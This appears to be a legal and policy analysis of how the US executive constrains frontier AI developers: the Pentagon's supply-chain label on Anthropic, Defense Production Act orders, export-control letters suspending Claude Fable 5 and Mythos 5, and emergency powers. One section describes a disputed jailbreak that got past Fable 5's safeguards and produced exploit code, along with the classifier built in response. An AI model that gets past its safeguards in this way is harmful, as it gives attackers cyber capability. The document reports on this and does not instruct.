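The majority began its analysis with the words "any person" and "manipulate". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that Katsas accepted Anthropic's good intentions but found them irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad,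 which press reports in the court record identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The majority held that these facts gave the Pentagon good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed.

Anthropic replied that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority accepted that Anthropic might not need one, because it shapes each new version through training and the military cannot keep using an old version forever. On less intrusive measures, the court allowed the Pentagon to cut ties completely instead of examining how every contractor used Claude. It also held that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm, since the Pentagon sent its reasons on 19 March, considered Anthropic's response and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract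 term, not for supporting AI regulation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Katsas as writing that balancing the technology's risks is a job for the president and the secretary.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, the word covers deliberate subversion and deceit, but not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She also pointed out that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

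The two rulings are compatible on statutory law, because the majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of section 3252. Their factual accounts are harder to reconcile. The refused tasks include an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the disputed operation. Michael's references to the press support Lin's account of the motive better than the majority's.

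The majority has a stronger case on the text. Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, which suggests it wanted the later law to reach more suppliers. But a law can cover more people without covering more kinds of conduct, and Henderson's objection is about the conduct. Frazier similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

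On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The section 4713 designation remains in force in the meantime.

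### How exclusion reaches training

An excluded company can keep training models, but it has less money to do so and its other customers become nervous. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures could cost it between 50% and 100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute. After the D.C. ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A ban that legally covers only Pentagon work can therefore affect a company's other business. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen during the case, and Lin answered that her injunction had been holding off the harm.

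The majority's reasoning also bears directly on successor models, because it treats training as the source of the risk. Through training, a developer decides what the next version will refuse to do, and every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier might be reason enough to exclude it. Unpredictability is common to all the developers, so the government would then choose which of them to exclude based on distrust.

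A developer that depends on federal work would have good reason to ask the Pentagon which restrictions it would tolerate before starting an expensive training run. No law would require this, but the Pentagon would in effect be informally approving part of the model's design. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, most of the pressure to ask will disappear, because a developer could state its restrictions openly and risk losing only the contract.

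### What the Defense Production Act contains

The Defense Production Act gives the president powers much closer to command. Under Title I, which contains the Act's main compulsory power, the president can require a company to fill a government order before any other. The Pentagon uses these priority orders regularly, including for software. The president can also require a capable company to accept a contract it does not want, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government used allocation during the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories, but it has barely used the power since, so courts have said little about its limits.

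Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden relied on it for the reporting rules in his 2023 executive order on AI, so he needed no new statute. The rules covered training activities and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Some Republicans called the rules overreach, and Trump later rescinded the order.

Hegseth's threat of February 2026 was far more coercive, because it apparently relied on Title I. He never issued an order, and Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. The threat did not change it, and Lin later counted the threat against the government, since a company cannot easily be both essential to national defence and a danger to it.

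The compulsory powers are temporary, and Congress has renewed them many times. The most recent extension that Rozenshtein describes ran through September 2026. On 8 October, after that extension ended, Trump announced plans to use the Act to spend up to $150 million on oil refineries under Title III, which covers financial support for industry, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). This is evidence that officials believed Title III was still available, but it does not establish that Congress renewed Title I, so it is unconfirmed whether the power to compel an AI company is still in force.

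### An existing model, a retrained model and computing capacity

If Title I is in force, its reach depends on whether the government wants something the company already sells. Suppose the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without the contractual limits on weapons and surveillance. The government would argue that it was ordering the same product, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic would argue that the order demands a new product because it doesn't offer unrestricted Claude to anyone. Federal rules normally let a company reject a priority order from a buyer that will not meet its usual terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that. Rozenshtein considers the question open but thinks the broad wording on allocation gives the government a slight advantage.

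An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe the Act lets the government force companies to make things they do not ordinarily make, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The Supreme Court has also grown sceptical of presidents who find vast powers in vague statutes, and recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. However, the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, which would help the government's case.

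The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused to order this, saying that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law than the Pentagon would, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining compels it to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has protected some choices that companies build into algorithms, but has not decided whether training a model is one of them.

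An order to train an entirely new model would face the same difficulties. An order for computing capacity is different, because a cloud provider that already sells time on its chips would struggle to argue that the government was asking for an unfamiliar product. A developer that uses its own cluster only for its own research would have a better defence, since the rules let companies reject orders for a service they do not supply. The government would then have to rely on the power to allocate facilities. In principle, that power could also keep chips away from a particular company's training run, which would amount to a veto. Blocking a training run this way would be a novel use of an almost untested provision, and a court would probably want clearer wording from Congress.

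The Act's definition of national defence would be a weak barrier in either case. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critical account for the Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have stretched that definition until the Act became a general tool for intervening in the economy. A military AI model is more clearly connected to national defence than an oil refinery is.

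### A worked example: first call on a training cluster

Suppose a developer has rented a cloud provider's entire cluster of 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, to train its next model. The Pentagon then places a priority order for 60,000 of the chips for the same 90 days to train its own model. Assume that Title I is in force and that the developer's run can continue at a proportionally slower pace on the remaining 40,000 chips.

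By day 90 the developer has completed 3.6 million chip-days of work. The remaining 5.4 million take another 54 days on the full cluster, so the run finishes almost two months late, on day 144, even though no official has forbidden it.

The cloud provider could challenge the order it received, but it has little reason to. The government is a paying customer, deliberate refusal is a crime, and the Act protects companies from damages claims when they break other contracts to obey a valid order. The developer has a stronger motive, and it could sue in a federal trial court because it lost computing time it had paid for. It might argue that the order exceeded the Act, that officials had no defensible reason for choosing this cluster, or that they were punishing it for something it had said. Another customer pushed off the cluster could also sue. A rival with its own chips, or a citizen worried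 about the concentration of power, would probably lack standing because neither has suffered a direct injury.

Rozenshtein expects a company in this position to obey under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. The Anthropic cases are a rough guide to the later stages. The table shows how long the developer would be delayed if it sued on the day the order took effect and the court ended the order at each point.

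| Stage reached in the Anthropic cases | Days after filing | Delay to the developer's run |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction in San Francisco | 17 | 10 days |
| D.C. Circuit's decision on an emergency stay | 30 | 18 days |
| Final judgment in San Francisco | 171 | 54 days |
| D.C. Circuit's ruling | 200 | 54 days |

Both courts handled the cases quickly, but even at that pace the last two stages would come long after the government's training run had ended. The developer's only realistic chance is in the first month, when it needs a judge to suspend the order before deciding whether it is lawful. Anthropic won a suspension in San Francisco but not in Washington. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation, after weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a military conflict, according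 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government would make the same argument about chips for a military training run. A developer with evidence of retaliation would have a better answer than one that could show only lost time and money.

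## Export controls and the review of new models before release

The Pentagon had leverage over Anthropic because it was the company's customer. In June 2026 the executive began to use a power under export law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. This power also applies to models the government does not plan to buy. By the end of that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had each limited a new model at the government's insistence or request, although Congress had passed no law requiring a licence.

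### The voluntary order of 2 June

The administration began with a voluntary scheme. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, decides which models qualify.

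The agencies also had to design a framework for developers who chose to take part. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The 30 days came before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. An agency could therefore still restrict a model if it had a separate legal basis for doing so.

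The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model and that a major developer could decline to participate. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed how it could restrict a model without relying on the order.

### The letter of 12 June

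On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

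Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which determine which goods, software and technology need a licence before they leave the country. The bureau normally changes those rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. With an "is informed" letter, it instead privately tells one company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect at once.

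Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China. Lutnick's letter was far broader because it applied to every foreigner.

The letter cited two sources of authority, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave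 officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners, regardless of their country or how they plan to use the model.

The letter also applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. Foreign persons include engineers on temporary work visas, but not citizens or lawful permanent residents. Lutnick's order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers abroad.

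Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Many requests also come through other companies' software, so the person asking may not be Anthropic's direct customer. Since any mistake could be a crime, the company switched both models off for everyone within hours. Americans lost access too, although the letter's licence requirement covered only foreigners.

Very few officials had to agree to the Anthropic letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

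### The disputed jailbreak

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's account as described by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that the jailbreak let the model be used as a cyber weapon, and officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. Sacks says that Anthropic refused and that the government reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort.

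Anthropic maintained that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read particular code and fix its flaws. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that, in tests, three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

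Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the work. The Commerce Department has published no comparable evidence. Kessler told the House committee that the letter was based on the government's own risk evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of his department. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have one serious gap, but the available evidence supports Anthropic's description of this gap better than Sacks's.

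The letter may have had another reason. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This concern would fit the regulation on military intelligence much better than a jailbreak found by an American company. But the report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

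Hoefer distinguishes two standards: officials could restrict a model only if it gave an adversary something that other models do not, or they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if similar models were already available. Anthropic's tests are close to a complete defence under the narrower standard but almost irrelevant under the broader one. Hoefer sees some sense in the broader standard, because nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread. It is also easier to apply, since officials would not need to know what every other model can do. But almost every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so the broader standard would let officials restrict nearly any of them. The department has not said which standard it used.

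That silence encouraged suspicion about why the department had singled out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designations in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But the security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, argued that Anthropic had invited the order by advertising its product as dangerous.

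### Two releases on official terms

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the launch to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. Neither office can issue an export order, but OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to around 20 companies, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

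Altman called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. In its announcement, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but going along with it was the best route to a broad release within weeks. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for the broad launch.

Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic on the same day as OpenAI's limited release. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his second letter allowed listed organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organizations at any time and to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

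He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. It also promised to assign staff to work with the government's testers and to set aside computing power for them.

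These promises go well beyond fixing one jailbreak. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had already mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that the two sides had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The government thus gained lasting influence over future releases in exchange for lifting an order that had been in force for less than three weeks and that no court had reviewed.

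### Whether remote access is an export

Whether the letter was legal depends on what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model as possible exports.

Export law fits a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself and anyone who obtained them could run a copy of the model. But Claude's weights stay on the company's servers and are never sent to customers, so a control on weights would not affect customers. It would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the weights directly.

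The model's answers might also qualify as technology, which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a hacking tool could meet that definition. This would justify blocking certain answers, but to ban the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that the letter targeted the models themselves and never identified which controlled items their answers would help anyone develop.

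Access to the running model is what mattered to customers, but it is the weakest basis. The deemed-export rule applies only when a company "releases" technology, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering a prompt does not release a model. The user sees the reply, but not the weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release. Mayer Brown cites three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, a change there would have been little need for if the department already had that power.

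The department's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers copy Claude's abilities this way. The essay compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes it. The comparison is a good guide to how the current rules work, but it does not show that distillation is harmless. The bureau could address that danger with a public rule redefining "release", which would be easier to defend than a private letter that assumed the new definition.

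On 15 June, before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible. Bloomberg published the letter the next day. The letter weakened the department's position because it relied on a regulation about particular countries and did not identify any military intelligence use that the models would serve.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to have the directive cancelled. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on whether remote access is an export. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana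 Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that other companies still faced the same threat of arbitrary disruption.

The department can therefore make the same argument again, and a court may not have time to rule on it. Even Anthropic's preliminary injunction against the Pentagon took almost as long to win as the export order lasted. Export cases are also harder to bring, because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the general law on judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger usually has to show that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

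### An unpublished framework and a public accord

On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to settle the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the discussions, whose accounts appear in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

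The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials want a version that is nearly ready to launch. Several parts of the government share the review. Models with openly available weights appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese models that most worry officials in Washington. This spares developers of open models some work, but they fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have the government's approval.

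Part of the framework may need to be secret, because publishing a test for hacking ability could help a developer train a model to pass it. That is a poor reason to withhold the definition of a covered model, the grounds for delaying a release or the name of the official who decides. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organizations asked Trump to publish the framework, except for anything that had to stay confidential for security (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the progressive group Public Citizen.

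Three weeks later, on 29 September, the administration acted much more publicly when Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and make an independent board committee responsible for the results.

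The accord covers training, which the June order's review process barely touches, but it gives no official a decision to make. It creates no legal requirements but leaves room for later legislation, and Trump described it as morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

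### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although none of them would on its own. On this view, the president now determines what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also describes the arrangement as de facto licensing. The administration says the framework is voluntary, and the disclaimer in the June order supports that position.

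One way to judge the dispute is to ask what would happen to a developer that refused to take part. Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler in July whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread when its developer bypasses the process in Trump's order. The official in charge of export controls was thus telling Congress that a company could face them for declining a voluntary process. This is better evidence of licensing than OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6, since OpenAI might have cooperated for its own reasons.

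There is some evidence for the administration's position, but it is weaker. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review under the framework, so it is uncertain whether Kessler's bureau would carry out the threat. The bureau's power also depends on foreign users and staff, and a court might reject its legal theory. The June letter did not punish Anthropic for skipping the review, since the framework did not exist yet and the company had worked with the government for weeks before launch to test Fable 5's safeguards. If Sacks is right, the company's offence was refusing a later request to fix or withdraw the model.

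That last fact helps the administration's case on motive, but it also means that cooperating before a release does not protect a developer afterwards. A licensing law normally gives an applicant published criteria, a written decision and a right of appeal. Under the present practice, a developer may have to wait for consent without any of those protections.

The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main concern is that secrecy would let officials, for example, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival release its own. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the framework and its list of partners are unpublished, so the public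 would have trouble finding out if it did.

"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the strongest closed American models reach the public. The term does not yet apply to training, because developers begin training runs without asking permission.

### What the same letter would do to a training run

An "is informed" letter could slow training by restricting the access of a developer's foreign staff to a model. A developer knows the nationalities of its employees, though not those of its customers, so it would not have to shut the model down for everyone inside the company, and citizens and permanent residents could keep working. The length of the delay would depend on which model the letter named.

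Suppose 100 researchers are developing a successor model and 40 of them are foreign persons. Each researcher produces one unit of work a day with an older model and two with the company's newest finished model, so the team normally produces 200. If the letter names the newest model, the 40 go back to the older one, which remains legal, and daily output drops to 160. If the letter names the successor and the 40 have to leave the project as a result, output drops to 120.

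The table shows how much normal working time the project would lose. Anthropic's foreign employees had to wait fourteen days before Lutnick let them use Mythos 5 again.

| Model named in the letter | Daily output | Time lost in 14 days | Time lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest finished model | 160 | 2.8 days | 73 days |
| The successor in development | 120 | 5.6 days | 146 days |

A short order would cause little delay, but a long one could make a company lose its lead. The actual delay could be longer if the excluded employees had skills nobody else on the team shared. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could bar the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Over the longer term, the control would make foreign researchers harder to recruit.

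The department would also have a stronger legal case than it had against remote access. Employees who handle weights have access to the technology itself, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay treat weights as the clearest candidate for control. Sending weights to a data centre abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense, so a developer that trained across several countries might need a licence to move its own model between sites. Officials could influence who worked on the successor, and where, by granting or refusing licences for particular employees and sites.

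They could not use the letter to stop a run that American staff carried out on American chips. The letter would also have less effect as AI took over more of the research, because a few citizens could direct many AI agents. Their foreign colleagues might still be unable to use the results. Another law firm's analysis, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a deemed export can occur when a foreign employee reaches a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool or an autonomous agent.

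Officials would also need to know that the successor existed. The Biden administration's reporting rules for large training runs are gone, and under the August framework the government asks for models that are almost ready to launch. By then the training is largely finished, and the company may already have used the model in its own research.

The framework may still restrict that use more than the June letter did. During the review, submitted models would reportedly stay in high-security environments and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan thinks this may apply to the developer's own staff. If it kept all 100 researchers in the example from using a new model for the full 30 days, they would work at half the speed the model would have allowed and lose 15 days of progress. That is more than five times what they would lose under the two-week letter against the newest model.

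## Emergency powers and official secrecy

A president can use export controls and military contracts at any time. Declaring a national emergency adds powers, a few of which could apply to the companies, data centres and networks that AI training depends on. If the president also makes the work secret, very few people outside the executive branch may know enough to object.

Only a presidential declaration unlocks these powers. On 2 December 2026 Senator Sanders called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor, but his speech changed no law, as Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could lead state and federal officials to treat emergency powers as normal before any emergency occurs.

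### How a president declares an emergency

According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*, some presidential powers are always available, while others stay dormant until the president formally declares an emergency. Congress set the usual procedure in the *National Emergencies Act* (1976). The president signs a proclamation, sends it to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register. Before using any dormant power, the president must name the statute that contains it. The emergency lapses after a year, but the president can renew it any number of times by publishing a notice in the 90 days before each anniversary. Successive presidents renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades.

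The Act does not define an emergency. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025), a critical account of Trump's declarations, reports that courts have held or suggested that they cannot review a president's decision to declare an emergency. A developer's lawsuit would therefore probably depend on what is allowed by the statute the president invoked, even if the emergency looked invented.

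The Brennan Center, the legal institute where Goitein works, catalogues the powers that an emergency declaration makes available. Its 2019 guide listed 123 provisions, according to the Cato Institute, and the Brennan Center counted another 13 that need a declaration by Congress. By 2025 Goitein put the number available to the president at 137. They range from troop deployments to farming, and most have nothing to do with AI. Those that might matter include powers to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval and to take over communications facilities.

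The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 study, examined whether the executive could license AI development without new legislation. It found that existing law could not support a complete licensing system, but that several statutes could support part of one. The liberal Center for American Progress has also suggested that the White House consider emergency economic powers for AI, so interest in using such statutes is not confined to one party.

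A president might not need to declare a new emergency. President Biden's 2023 order telling the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers relied on an emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015. Reusing an old emergency attracts less attention. It also gives Congress more reason not to end the emergency, because doing so would end any sanctions on foreign hackers that depended on the same declaration.

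### Economic powers over foreign dealings

Presidents have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) as the sole or main statute in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The act lets the president investigate, block or prohibit transactions and dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The threat behind the emergency must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States.

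These conditions fit some training runs much better than others. Suppose a Chinese company rents American chips through a cloud provider to train a frontier model. The transaction has a foreign party, and the president could plausibly describe the resulting model as a foreign threat. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to report such customers. Under the same statute, a president could also forbid the rental, which would stop the run.

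The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could also require a safety evaluation before an American developer sells access abroad, although this would control only release, not training.

The hardest case for the government is an American company training a model with American staff in its own data centre. If officials fear the model itself, the threat is domestic. They could point instead to the risk that China will steal it, or to the company's foreign shareholders. Courts have sometimes interpreted foreign interest broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to unfreeze the money of Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, because foreigners stood to benefit from it. But the charity existed largely to send money abroad. Stopping a domestic training run because a foreign fund owns a few per cent of the developer would require a much broader interpretation.

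A further limit is the Berman Amendment, an exemption for "informational materials" that Congress added in 1988 to stop presidents from using sanctions to block books, films and other information from crossing the border. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok partly on this ground. A chatbot's answers look similar to these materials, and Harvard Law Review notes that Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over Fable 5, made this argument in its complaint. However, the Treasury reads the exemption as covering only works that already exist, and a model produces an answer only when somebody asks for it.

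Model weights exist before a sale, but people cannot read them the way they read a book. The Institute for Law & AI considers it uncertain whether IEEPA's exemption would cover sending weights overseas. If it does, a president could not use IEEPA to stop a company from publishing its weights worldwide, which may be the release that officials most want to prevent.

The statute also distinguishes freezing property from taking it. Goitein explains that the president can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only if it belongs to a foreign enemy. The government could not use IEEPA to take ownership of an American data centre. But a freeze could still stop a run, because a company that cannot make payments soon loses its electricity and rented chips.

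### Communications powers

Section 706(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz. The president must first proclaim a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. Lawyers often call the provision section 606, after its place in the U.S. Code.

Computer processors run at a few gigahertz and leak some radiation, so the Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could arguably include most of the machines in a data centre. That reading is difficult because the statute also requires the device to be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress revised this part in 1951 to keep an enemy from navigating by American transmitters, and a rack of AI chips could not be used that way. The institute rates the power as unlikely to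 be used on AI. No president has applied the section to computers, but the institute's claim that no president has ever invoked it is too strong, since President Roosevelt issued an order on the control of radio stations three days after Pearl Harbor.

Subsection (d) covers wire communications and has no navigation clause. It applies only if the president proclaims a state or threat of war, so an ordinary emergency is not enough. The president may then close "any facility or station for wire communication" or hand it to a government department. The cables and switches that connect a data centre to the internet fit this language well, but it is less clear that the chips inside do.

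If the president closed only the connections, the company's customers would lose access at once, but a training run inside a single building could continue. A run spread over several distant sites would stop because the sites have to exchange updates as the model learns. This power would therefore give the president more control over access to existing models than over most training.

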